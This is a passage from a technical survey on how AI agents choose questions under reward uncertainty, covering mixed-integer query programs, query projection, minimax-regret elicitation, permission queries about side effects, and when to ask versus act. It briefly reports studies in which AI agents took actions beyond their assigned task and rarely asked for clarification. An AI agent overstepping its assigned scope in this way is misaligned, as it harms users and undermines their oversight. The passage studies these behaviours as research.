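The occupancy measure x(s, a) from the linear program for ordinary planning makes it possible to search all policies at once. The difficulty is the maximum with zero in the objective, which a linear program can't express when it is maximising. Zhang and colleagues add a number yᵣ for the improvement under each candidate and a switch zᵣ that is either 0 or 1. This gives a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers:

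$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,y,z}\quad &\sum_r\psi(r)\,y_r\\
\text{subject to}\quad
& y_r\le\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-m_r+M(1-z_r) &&\text{for all } r\\
& y_r\le M z_r &&\text{for all } r\\
&\sum_{a'}x(s',a')=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,T(s,a,s')+\delta(s',s_0) &&\text{for all } s'\\
& x(s,a)\ge 0 &&\text{for all } s,a\\
& z_r\in\{0,1\} &&\text{for all } r
\end{aligned}$$

- **Improvement.** If zᵣ is 1, the first constraint limits yᵣ to the amount by which the new policy beats mᵣ. If zᵣ is 0, the large number M makes this constraint irrelevant.
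- **No improvement.** If zᵣ is 0, the second constraint stops yᵣ from rising above zero, so the new policy gets no credit under r. If zᵣ is 1, M makes this constraint irrelevant.
- **Visits.** The third constraint is the balance of visits and arrivals from ordinary planning. The term δ(s′, s₀) is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state.
- **Valid numbers.** The last two constraints rule out negative visits and half-set switches.

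M only has to exceed the largest possible gap between two policies' values under the same candidate. In the yard example, any number above 10 is large enough.

The switches matter because the person can still choose an older policy when the new one is worse. Without them, adding A to B would count as a gain of 10 under r₁ and losses of 6, 4 and 4 under the other three reward functions, for an average of −1. With them, the losses count as zero, and the average gain is 2.5.

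Once the switches are set, what remains is ordinary planning for the mean reward of the candidates that are switched on. Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that each policy in an optimal query is the best one for the mean reward of some subset of the candidates. In "A or B?", plan A is best for r₁ alone and B is among the best for the other three. They state this for every optimal query, but their proof sketch shows only that at least one optimal query has this form. An optimal query could also contain a policy that the person would never pick.

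For the 150-square grid with ten reward candidates, the program has 450 occupancy variables and ten switches. The switches have 1,024 settings, compared with 4 × 10⁷¹ policies. A solver can often rule out most settings without trying them, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case grows combinatorially with the number of candidates. Thirty candidates give about a billion settings. For problems with many candidates, they suggest approximate methods such as policy gradients, which improve a policy in small steps.

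### What the greedy guarantee covers

The greedy query reaches at least a fraction

$$1-\Big(\frac{k-1}{k}\Big)^k$$

of the highest possible EUS. The fraction is 0.75 for k = 2 and 0.68 for k = 4, and it falls towards 0.63 as k grows. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, because a policy adds less to a query that already contains good alternatives. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best query. In the yard, the greedy query "B or A?" is in fact the best pair.

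The 75% guarantee covers total value, which includes what the agent could get without asking. Suppose acting at once is worth 9, and the best two-way question would raise this to 10. The guarantee ensures only 7.5, less than the agent already has. The argument doesn't support the same fraction for EVOI, although Cohn and colleagues state it. The first policy in the greedy query is the one the agent would have followed anyway, so it adds no EVOI. For k = 2, only one step remains, and it guarantees half of the best possible gain. The argument also requires that policy values are never negative. A designer can ensure this by adding a constant to every value, but the 75% then applies to a total that includes the constant.

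### From policies to short trajectories

A policy specifies an action for every state, which is too much for most people to compare. The agent needs a simpler question, such as a choice between short trajectories. It could also build a trajectory query greedily, but the guarantee would no longer apply because a short trajectory isn't a complete plan that the agent can follow. In their slides on the method, Zhang and colleagues warn that the result could be arbitrarily far from the best.

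They instead use query projection, a method from Cohn's thesis. The agent first constructs the policy query it would like to ask. It then looks through the questions it can actually ask for the one whose answer best predicts the answer to the policy query. If q\* is the policy query and Q the set of askable questions, it chooses

$$\arg\min_{q\in Q}H(q^*\mid q),$$

where H(q\* | q) is the average entropy that would remain in the answer to q\* after the agent heard the answer to q.

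In the yard, the ideal query is "A or B?", and the robot starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Suppose it shows the owner two short clips, one of it stepping onto the flower bed and one of it turning aside. Only an owner with r₁ would pick the first clip, so her choice leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. Clips of the robot approaching the first or the second spot would leave all 0.81 bits if she picks at random when neither spot matters to her. If those were the only clips the robot could show, projection would have no good question to choose.

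Projection also reduces the amount of planning. To compute the EVOI of 1,000 two-way questions, the agent would have to plan 2,000 times. With projection, it uses planning only to construct the ideal query and predict how the person would answer, not to evaluate every askable question. Cohn found that the method chose a question that was nearly the best when the askable set covered a balanced range and included some very valuable questions.

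For trajectory queries, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Construct the greedy policy query.
2. For each policy in it, pick one of the reward candidates under which that policy beats the others, and find the best policy for that candidate alone.
3. From each possible start state, simulate short runs of these new policies and estimate how much uncertainty the person's choice would leave about the ideal query.
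4. Choose a start state and show her one run of each new policy from there.

(They write that the robot chooses the start state with the highest estimate, but their definition of projection requires the lowest.)

The second step is needed because a policy from the greedy query may be a compromise that suits several candidates fairly well but does not resemble what anyone would do. This matters because Zhang and colleagues assume the person picks the run closest to her own preferred behaviour, as in Wilson and colleagues' model but without errors. The reward collected in a short run could be misleading, since she may want the robot to pass up a reward now to reach a larger one later.

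Agents can also simplify questions by leaving out details. The method in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) has a user compare items described by only a few attributes. Finding the best such question is again a hard combinatorial problem, so the method uses continuous optimisation to search for it.

### Collecting rocks

Zhang and colleagues tested both parts of their method in a 5 × 30 grid with randomly placed rocks. The robot starts in the middle of the southern edge and can move north, north-east or north-west. With probability 0.05, it ends up in one of these three directions at random. Each reward candidate gives a positive reward for a different group of rocks and −1 for all the others, and the robot considers all candidates equally likely. The size of the positive reward depends on the setting:

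| Setting | Positive reward per rock |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 under every candidate |
| 2 | 2 under half the candidates, 1 under the rest |
| 3 | 5 under one candidate, 1 under the rest |

The first experiment compared ways of constructing a policy query for ten candidates and k = 2. The greedy query had an EVOI close to that of the best query and took much less time to find. Another method, similar to APRIL, draws random subsets of the candidates, plans for each subset's mean reward and keeps the policies with the highest EUS. The greedy query always beat the best of 10 samples from this method. In setting 3 it matched the best query and also beat the best of 50 samples, because random subsets seldom produced a policy that collected the few valuable rocks.

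For trajectory queries, they compared projection with random questions and with two rules from Wilson and colleagues, Expected Belief Change and Query by Disagreement. They adapted both rules to draw the best policies for individual reward candidates and to offer more than two runs. Each run lasted four steps, and they averaged the results over 40 trials. Finding the best trajectory query would have taken too long even in this small domain, so they used the best policy query as an upper limit when they could compute it.

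With two options and either five or ten candidates, projection had a higher EVOI than the other trajectory methods. Its lead was larger in settings 2 and 3, where confusing some candidates loses more reward than confusing others. In setting 3, for example, the robot mainly needs to know whether the candidate with the reward of 5 is the true one. The other methods select questions that change belief a lot or distinguish very different behaviours, whether or not this affects the reward much.

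The lead shrank with four options for five candidates and with eight options for ten, because a robot that can offer nearly as many runs as there are candidates can separate most of the candidates without choosing the runs carefully. With eight options, all the trajectory methods also fell further behind the greedy policy query, because the robot can't easily find eight short runs from the same start that are as informative as eight complete policies.

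Projection took longer to compute than the two older rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that a few extra seconds are worthwhile if the person gets a simpler and more useful question. But they didn't test how easily people could answer, since a program chose the runs using the response model the robot assumed.

### Driving and repeated questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method in a simplified driving task. The robot considers five kinds of driver. One avoids other cars, another prefers to hit them, and a third changes lanes just before a collision. The last two also avoid other cars, but one prefers the leftmost lane and the other prefers the rightmost.

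Suppose the robot can show runs that go left, right or straight into the car ahead. To find out whether the person wants to hit other cars, it should show the run that goes straight and either of the others. Query by Disagreement shows the left and right runs because they are furthest apart, so it misses the most important difference. Expected Belief Change scores the pairs about equally, since any pair would change the robot's belief. With two options, projection did as well as the greedy policy query and better than Expected Belief Change, which caught up as the number of options grew.

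These tests measure the value of a single question, which projection is designed to maximise. The robot can also repeat projection after each answer, and Zhang and colleagues report that it still did best when only a few questions were allowed. With more questions, they found that Expected Belief Change ruled out close to half the remaining candidates each time. This strategy works well once the number of two-way questions approaches log₂ of the number of candidates, which is between three and four for ten candidates. If the robot can ask roughly as many questions as there are candidates, every method except random questioning finds the true reward function. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for these comparisons and leave finding good sequences of questions to future work.

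Cohn and colleagues prove that an agent planning several questions together may need to ask which of several sets contains the best policy, instead of offering a choice between single policies. In the yard example, the two-question sequence worth 4.0 starts with such a question, which amounts to "Is your favourite plan in {A, B} or {C, D}?" Two questions that each compare a single pair of plans are worth at most 3.5.

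The same greedy method can help construct such a sequence. For n questions with k answers each, the agent first builds one policy query with kⁿ options, then divides those options into sets. Cohn and colleagues warn that people would find questions about sets hard to answer unless the sets matched categories they already understood. For example, the owner of the yard has no obvious reason to group crossing the flower bed with serving the first spot.

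## Asking about side effects and guarding against the worst case

The query methods so far rank questions by averages over a belief, and a designer may be unable to justify the probabilities in that belief. Even if the probabilities are right, an agent that plans for the average will sometimes do something its owner finds unacceptable. The agent can instead plan for the worst case, and ask questions to limit how bad that case can be or to get permission before it changes anything.

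### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin rule judges a policy by its lowest value under any reward candidate and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in R}V^\pi_r$$

Minimax regret looks at missed opportunities as well. The regret of a policy under r is the gap between its value and V\*ᵣ, the value of the best policy for r. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

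$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in R}\big(V^*_r-V^\pi_r\big)$$

Neither formula contains the belief ψ. In the yard, the two rules disagree:

| Plan | Average value | Lowest value | Regret under r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −4 | 0, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 10, 0, 2, 2 | 10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 10, 2, 0, 2 | 10 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 10, 2, 2, 0 | 10 |

Maximin and planning for the mean reward both send the robot round the flower bed. Minimax regret sends it across, because the regret is at most 6 for crossing but could be 10 for going round. This rule treats a trampled bed and a missed shortcut as the same kind of loss, so it is a poor choice for a designer who considers trampling unacceptable.

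The robot can do better by choosing a plan at random. Suppose it picks A with probability p and splits the rest equally between the other plans. Its expected regret is 10(1 − p) under r₁ and 4/3 + 14p/3 under each of the others. These are equal at p = 13/22, where the regret is about 4.1. Randomizing also helps under maximin, where a 1/22 chance of crossing raises the lowest expected value from 0 to 0.45. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also gives an example in which the best maximin decision is random. But these figures are averages over the robot's random choice, so the owner still loses her flowers if she minds and the robot happens to pick A.

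Minimax regret in effect assumes the worst-case belief about which candidate is true. An adversary who drew the true candidate at random, with probabilities chosen to make the robot's regret as large as possible, would draw r₁ with probability 7/22. That is the belief at which a robot planning for the mean reward is indifferent between crossing and going round.

Minimax regret can also change its choice because of a plan the robot would never follow. Suppose a fifth plan is worth 12 under r₂ and −20 under the other candidates. Its own regret can reach 30, so the robot rejects it. But it raises A's regret under r₂ from 6 to 16, and the best single plan is now B, with a largest regret of 10. Maximin can't choose between plans if the list includes a candidate under which every plan is worth −100, because all the plans then tie. Such a candidate doesn't affect minimax regret, because every plan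 has zero regret under it.

### Narrowing the bounds until the regret is small

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses minimax regret to choose both a policy and the questions to ask. The agent knows only a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state, and it asks bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?" The person can answer by comparing two outcomes in a standard gamble, and her answer tightens one of the bounds.

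Suppose going round the bed is worth 2 and crossing it is worth 10 minus the damage, which is somewhere between 0 and 14. The largest possible regret is 6 for crossing and 8 for going round. The robot asks whether the damage is at least 7. If the owner says no, crossing is certainly best. If she says yes, going round has a regret of at most 1. Her answer settles or nearly settles the decision, even though it leaves a 7-unit range of possible damage.

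To find the policy with the least regret in a larger problem, the agent plays out a game against an adversary who picks the reward function:

1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against a short list of reward functions.
2. Search the whole permitted range for the reward function under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the list implied, stop. Otherwise add the function to the list and return to step 1.

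The search in step 2 is the slow part because it needs an on-off variable for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting these variables take fractional values, which was much faster and gave a minimax regret that was off by well under 10% on average. Maximin is easier to compute because the agent can work backwards one time step at a time. This shortcut fails for regret because it would let the adversary give one state different rewards at different times.

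For each question, the agent multiplies the width of each action's reward interval by how often its own policy, or the adversary's best policy, takes that action. It then asks about the midpoint of the interval with the largest product. In random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, this rule brought the largest possible regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. A rule that always asked about the widest interval cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

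Regan and Boutilier also ran the method on a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. When the agent planned by maximin instead, its questions covered 68%, and its policies were worse even by the maximin criterion.

The agent can also use the largest regret to decide when to stop asking questions. Once it falls below a threshold τ, no other policy can beat the agent's by more than τ under any reward function consistent with the answers. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, applied this rule to a simulated system that prompts a person with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. A caregiver would have to supply 12 reward parameters, such as the penalty for an intrusive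 prompt. The bound on regret fell to 20% of its starting level after about 12 questions, and the agent identified the optimal policy after about 60. To avoid delays between questions, the agent stored less than 5% of the policies that could be optimal, and used the ten seconds it waited for each answer to replace those that earlier answers had ruled out.

The method's weakness is that it treats every answer as final. Suppose the damage to the bed is really 12, and the owner mistakenly says it is less than 7. The robot crosses and calculates that its regret is zero, but it actually loses 4. A Bayesian agent that allowed for mistakes would keep some probability on the true value and could recover later. Regan and Boutilier simulated accurate answers and left noisy ones to future work.

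### Treating unknown features as untouchable

A threshold on regret still lets the agent trade damage against convenience. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) rules this out. It describes each state by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open, and has the robot sort them into three groups. The robot knows that it may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It has to treat the unknown features as locked until the person says otherwise. It then follows the best policy that obeys this rule. The designer can find this policy with the linear program over occupancy measures by forbidding visits to states where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

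Under this rule, the robot in the yard goes round the bed until the owner permits it to cross. Zhang and colleagues also use minimax regret, but only to choose which question the robot asks. However it ranks its questions, the robot still needs permission to cross.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. A slower route goes through another room and a door, which the robot can reach by moving the first box, moving the second box or, slowest of all, walking round them. The robot has no reason to ask about the building's third box or its other door, because it would gain nothing by touching either.

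Zhang and colleagues call a policy dominating if it is the best one for some combination of answers, and a feature relevant if some dominating policy changes it. The robot finds both together:

1. Plan as if every unknown feature were free. The route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. Lock the carpet and plan again. The new route moves the first box and opens the door, so both of these are relevant.
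3. Keep locking different combinations of the relevant features found so far, until the robot has dealt with them all and no new ones turn up.

It can skip many combinations. If the best route with the carpet locked doesn't touch the second box, locking that box as well changes nothing. This avoids solving 11 of the 16 planning problems in the example. In the worst case, though, each additional relevant feature doubles the work.

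### Choosing which features to ask about

Suppose the robot already has a safe route and may interrupt the person once, to ask about k features. For each possible query Q, it imagines an adversary who picks a dominating policy π′ that changes at most k unknown features. The adversary declares exactly those features free. Write F(π′) for the features and V\*(G) for the best value the robot can get if it has permission to change only the unknown features in G. The largest regret of the query is

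$$\mathrm{MR}(Q)=\max_{\pi'}\big(V^{\pi'}-V^*(Q\cap F(\pi'))\big).$$

Say that the best route crosses carpets 1 and 2 and is worth 10. Avoiding carpet 2 lowers this to 9. Another route crosses only carpet 3 and is worth 6, and a route with no carpets is worth 0. The robot may ask about two carpets:

| Query | Adversary's route | Best the robot can do | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Over 3, worth 6 | 0 | 6 |
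| 1 and 3 | Over 1 and 2, worth 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | Over 1 and 2, worth 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot should ask about carpets 1 and 3. A greedy heuristic, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier, looks for the route that causes the most regret and adds all of that route's features to the query. Here it would ask about carpets 1 and 2. If the person says no to carpet 1, the robot has no permission for anything useful. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the heuristic makes the same mistake.

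Two theorems shorten the search for the best query. The first, query dominance, relies on the route the adversary chose in response to a query the robot has already evaluated. Any other query that covers no additional features of that route has at least as much regret, because the adversary can choose the same route again. In a building with more carpets, the robot could therefore skip all other pairs that leave out carpet 3.

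The sufficient-feature theorem lets the robot ignore some features. The robot starts with a small set of features and adds those that the adversary's routes change. Once the adversary's reply to every k-feature query from the set changes only features in the set, the best of these queries is the best overall. Zhang and colleagues only sketch a proof, but the result follows from query dominance. If a query includes features outside the set, they can be replaced with features from the set. The adversary's reply to the new query changes only features in the set, and the new query covers all the features in the set that the old one did. The old query therefore has at least as much regret.

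Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 6 × 6 office, with the robot in one corner and the switch in the opposite corner. Ten carpets lay in random cells. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while crossing a bare cell carried a random penalty between 0 and 1. Two edges of the office had no carpets, so a safe route always existed. Over 1,500 trials, the algorithm found queries as good as those from a brute-force search, and its running time grew much more slowly with k.

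The greedy heuristic usually did well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets, but did worse than the algorithm as that number grew. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random queries worked well. The algorithm's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, which allows 210 different queries. The algorithm also had lower average regret than the heuristic when each carpet had a fixed chance of being free, unless that chance was close to 0 or 1.

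Permissions can be more detailed than yes or no. A person may let the robot open a door as long as the robot closes it again. In this version, the greedy heuristic uses both its questions on one door, one about whether the robot may open it and the other about whether the robot may leave it open. The minimax-regret query covers the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step.

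### When no safe plan is known

Sometimes every route to the switch changes something that the robot doesn't know it may change. For this case, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) has the robot ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. A safe policy must also reach the goal, so standing still doesn't count. To ask as few questions as possible on average, the robot needs a probability that each feature is free to change. These probabilities affect only the order of the questions. If they are wrong, the robot may ask more questions than necessary, but it still changes nothing without permission.

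Suppose both routes to the switch cross carpet 1. One then crosses carpet 2 and the other carpet 3. The robot has two lists of sets to work through:

- **To prove that no route is safe**, it needs a locked feature on every route. The sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so it is enough to learn that carpet 1 is locked, or that 2 and 3 both are.
- **To find a safe route**, it needs a free feature in every minimal blocking set, meaning a smallest group of features that would close all routes if locked. These sets are {1} and {2, 3}, so carpet 1 and one of the others must be free.

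Both are set-cover problems, where the goal is to find a few items that include at least one from every set on a list. In the textbook version, the solver can choose which items count. The robot can't, because the person's answer determines which of the two lists a feature helps with.

(Zhang and colleagues compute the blocking sets with a formula that keeps only those sharing exactly one feature with each route. This can miss some. If the best route crosses carpets 1 and 2 and slower routes cross only one of them, locking both closes every route, but the formula discards the pair because it shares two features with the best route.)

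Let the chances that the three carpets are free be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. An obvious heuristic is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about its most promising feature. It starts with carpet 2. If that carpet is free, the answer about carpet 1 settles the matter. If it is locked, the robot asks about carpet 3, and then about carpet 1 if 3 is free. The expected number of questions is

$$0.6\times2+0.4\,(0.6\times3+0.4\times2)=2.24.$$

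It is better to start with carpet 1. Half the time the carpet is locked and the robot can stop at once. Otherwise it asks about carpet 2, and about carpet 3 only if 2 is locked:

$$0.5\times1+0.5\,(0.6\times2+0.4\times3)=1.7.$$

Zhang and colleagues' simpler heuristic scores a feature by the share of each list that the answer is expected to cover. Carpet 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75 and the others score 0.5 each, so the heuristic finds the best order. When the chances are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, it still starts with carpet 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average, although starting with carpet 2 would take only 2.09. A safe route exists only 17% of the time in this case, so the robot should focus on proving that there is none. Their other heuristic accounts for this by weighting each list by the probability of its outcome and estimating how many questions remain.

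They compared the heuristics in 6 × 6 grids with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Both asked close to the fewest possible questions, and the one that weights the outcomes came closer. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds per question. Each relevant carpet can be unknown, free or locked, so the method has to plan over up to 4.8 million states of knowledge. Heuristics that worked on only one list did well when the carpets were nearly all free or nearly all locked, but less well in between.

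On a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, the robot could no longer list every route, so it searched for five seconds before each question. The weighted heuristic again did best. The robot used the linear program to check whether a safe policy existed, to avoid drawing false conclusions from incomplete lists. Zhang and colleagues proved that greedy questions are nearly optimal if the robot knows in advance which outcome is true. They have no such bound for the heuristics the robot actually uses.

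### Where the guarantee can fail

The rule protects only the features in the robot's model. If the model includes the carpet but not the cat, the robot can let the cat out on a route it considers safe. More questions won't help, because the cat isn't among the features the robot can ask about. Other worst-case guarantees share this limit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains an agent against an adversary who chooses the training environments, to stop the agent from learning a goal that only happens to fit those environments. Its theorem covers every shift within the specified set of environments but none outside it.

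The person also has to understand what the robot is asking. Zhang and colleagues assume that she does, but *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) warns that she may understand the world differently from the agent. She may allow the robot to open "door 2" without realising that it leads to the street. She may also be happy for either of two doors to be open, but not both. Zhang and colleagues treat the permissions as independent, so if she approved each door separately, the robot could leave both open. They suggest asking about combinations of features, but the number of possible questions then grows quickly.

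Finally, her answers have to be right. Suppose she wrongly approves a locked feature 5% of the time. If the robot asks about ten locked features, she has a 40% chance of wrongly approving at least one. So asking more questions adds some risk as well as removing some, and a robot that takes every yes at face value can't detect the mistakes.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied how people use such permissions. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The share of out-of-scope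 actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in this third group than in the group that reviewed every action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because a participant approved them when asked.

The study shows that people often approve actions they never requested, and a robot following Zhang and colleagues' rule would treat each approval as permission. Some participants may not have minded those actions, though, and nothing real was at stake in the simulation. Asking may still be useful, since the group that reviewed every action did better.

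### Learning penalties and changing the surroundings

The rule can also be too strict. Some tasks are impossible without side effects, and sorting features into free and locked cannot represent damage that the person would dislike but accept. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot learns a penalty for each side effect and weighs it against the task objective. It starts by assuming that none of its actions does harm, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' assumption. It groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where its predictions have been wrong. It chooses between formats such as approvals, corrections and demonstrations based on how much it has learned from each, how much effort each takes and how likely the person is to respond.

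In four simulated tasks, this method kept penalties no higher than the other methods of choosing feedback did. In one task, a robot had to cross a city without damaging the grass. Its average travel cost was 49 (standard error 14), compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew all the penalties. When the robot used only one feedback format, corrections worked best, but they required a person to watch it constantly.

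The robot initially assumes its actions are harmless, which makes errors more dangerous because it applies no penalty to any harm it fails to learn about. Ranking queries can add such errors. The robot asks which of two actions is safer, then marks the chosen one acceptable and the other unacceptable. If both are unsafe, the simulated person picks one at random and the robot learns that a harmful action is acceptable. Anand and Saisubramanian otherwise assume accurate feedback and leave tests with people to future work.

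The person can sometimes remove the problem without answering any questions. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), she makes small changes to the surroundings that reduce the harm without getting in the way of the task. For example, the owner of the yard could lay a plank over the flower bed so that the robot can take its direct route without knowing how much she cares about the flowers. She has to notice the danger herself, but she may recognise one that the robot has no feature for.

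Agents may not ask for clarification unless they are designed to. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks with missing details, found that they rarely asked when the user left the constraints unclear. It advises users to state beforehand what the agent may access and which changes need approval, which amounts to giving the agent the lists of free and locked features. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action. Zhang and colleagues' basic rule doesn't distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, so the robot needs the same permission to open a door as to break a vase.

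## Deciding when to ask and when to act

Every question takes up the person's time, so the agent has to decide how many are worth asking. The simplest rule is to keep asking while the best question's EVOI exceeds the penalty for asking it, and then act. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier measures this penalty in the same units as the reward and lets it represent mental effort, waiting time or anything else that makes a question a burden.

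Suppose each question in the yard reduces the robot's reward by 1. The question "A or B?" has an EVOI of 2.5, so the robot asks it. If the owner says B, three candidates remain and every plan round the bed is worth 0.67. Asking "B or C?" would raise this to 1.33, but that gain of 0.67 is less than the 1 lost by asking. The robot therefore stops asking and follows plan B, although it will serve the wrong spot two times in three.

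### Where looking one question ahead fails

This rule is myopic, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose x and y are independent facts, each true with probability 1/2. Accepting a gamble gives a reward of 1 if they match (both true or both false) and −1 if they don't, and declining it gives 0. Learning x alone leaves the chance of a match at 1/2, so the answer has no value, and the same is true of y. An agent that learns both can accept the gamble only when it will win, for an average reward of 0.5. If asking each question reduces the reward by 0.1, asking both gives an average net reward of 0.3, but a myopic agent never asks the first question.

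The rule can also make the robot start with the wrong question. If each question in the yard reduces the reward by 0.9, the robot asks "A or B?" and then stops asking, for an average of 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1. Asking the two questions about pairs of candidates would give an average of 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2. Starting with "A or B?" is better if each question subtracts more than 1.

An agent can avoid these mistakes by looking further ahead, but the amount of computation grows quickly. With 100 yes-or-no questions, looking three questions ahead means planning for up to 200³, or 8 million, possible sequences of questions and answers.

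### Questions as actions

The exact solution treats asking as one more kind of action. Boutilier describes the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. The hidden part here is the person's reward function, which never changes. A question costs c(q) and changes only the agent's belief, while a final decision ends the process. Without discounting, the value of holding belief ψ is

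$$V^*(\psi)=\max\Big\{\max_\pi V^\pi_{\bar r_\psi},\ \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\sum_o P(o\mid q,\psi)\,V^*(\psi_o)\Big]\Big\},$$

where ψₒ is the belief after answer o. The first option is to stop and plan for the mean reward. The second is to ask the best question and continue from the new belief, perhaps by asking another.

This equation solves the gamble correctly. If each question reduces the agent's return by c, the agent expects 0.5 − c before the second question and 0.5 − 2c before the first, so it asks both if c is below 0.25, without needing a separate stopping rule. In a reward-uncertain MDP, the agent can also mix questions with ordinary actions, and the full state includes both the visible state of the world and the hidden reward function.

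The equation is hard to solve because it needs a value for each of infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier's version also has infinitely many questions, since a standard gamble can use any probability. If the agent starts with a Gaussian belief about the utilities, each answer cuts every piece of the belief in two, so ten answers produce 1,024 pieces.

Boutilier's approximation learns the value of asking each type of question under a single piece, then averages over the pieces. In general this average is only an upper bound, although *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* presents it as exact. Suppose one piece puts all its probability on r₁, the other puts all of its probability on r₂, and no question can tell them apart. With equal weights, the average value is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 before costs. But the robot doesn't know which piece is right, so its best option is to cross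 the bed, which averages 3.

### Asking when every action is too risky

Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, avoid solving the full problem by asking an expert for help only when acting looks too risky. Their agent may be unsure of the dynamics and of what its sensors mean, as well as the reward, so each candidate is a complete model m of the task. The expected loss of an action, which they call its Bayes risk, is

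$$L(a)=\sum_m p(m)\,\big[Q^*_m(a^*_m)-Q^*_m(a)\big],$$

where a\*ₘ is the best action under model m. (Doshi-Velez and colleagues write losses as negative numbers.) The agent finds the action with the smallest expected loss. If that loss exceeds the cost of a question, ξ, the agent asks the expert what to do and follows the answer. Otherwise it acts.

In the gamble, accepting and declining both have an expected loss of 0.5, so this agent asks for advice whenever the penalty for asking is less than 0.5. It succeeds where the myopic agent failed partly because it can ask the expert for the right action rather than for a single fact.

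Q\*ₘ takes a shortcut by assuming the agent will know the true model from the next step onwards. The agent therefore never takes an ordinary action just to learn which model is right. It may also accept a loss of almost ξ at every step without asking, which can total almost 20ξ if the discount factor is 0.95. Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove a weak lower bound on the agent's total reward. If the risk estimate has a 5% chance of failing at each step, the bound gives a weight of only 0.49 to near-optimal behaviour and the rest to receiving the worst possible reward forever. They expect much better results in practice because most tasks have no inescapable traps.

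The Bayes-risk rule performed about as well as a standard solver's policy on a dialogue task with four possible reward functions, which was small enough for the solver to handle the full POMDP. Being able to ask made little difference to the median reward but greatly reduced the variance in reward, because the agent made fewer serious mistakes. With 48 models, standard solvers found only poor policies.

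They then used six standard problems with 2 to 26 states, in which the agent had to learn the whole model over 5,000 steps. A program acted as the expert. The agent that could ask performed well from the start and generally asked less as it learned. By the end, it was ahead of an agent that couldn't ask by 60 units of reward in a problem about avoiding a tiger behind one of two doors, and by 125 in a gridworld. But the agent that couldn't ask never received any information about the reward, so the gap shows the benefit of having an expert at all. To test the timing of the questions, they would have needed to include an agent that asked equally often but at random moments.

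### What to do while waiting

A busy person may not answer the agent's question immediately. Cohn, Durfee and Singh point out in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* that the agent must then decide what to ask and how to act while waiting as a single choice, because an answer can arrive too late to be useful.

Suppose the yard's owner takes two minutes to answer "A or B?", asking reduces the robot's reward by 1, and each idle minute reduces it by 0.5. If the robot stands still while it waits, it gains 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. If it spends the time fetching tools that every plan requires, it loses no time and gains 1.5. If it sets off round the bed and can't turn back, it can't use the answer and loses 1 by asking.

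For a question q and a waiting policy π, the total value from state s is

$$-c(q)+\rho_q(s,\pi)+\sum_{s'}T^q(s'\mid s,\pi)\sum_oP(o\mid q)\,V^*_{\bar r_o}(s').$$

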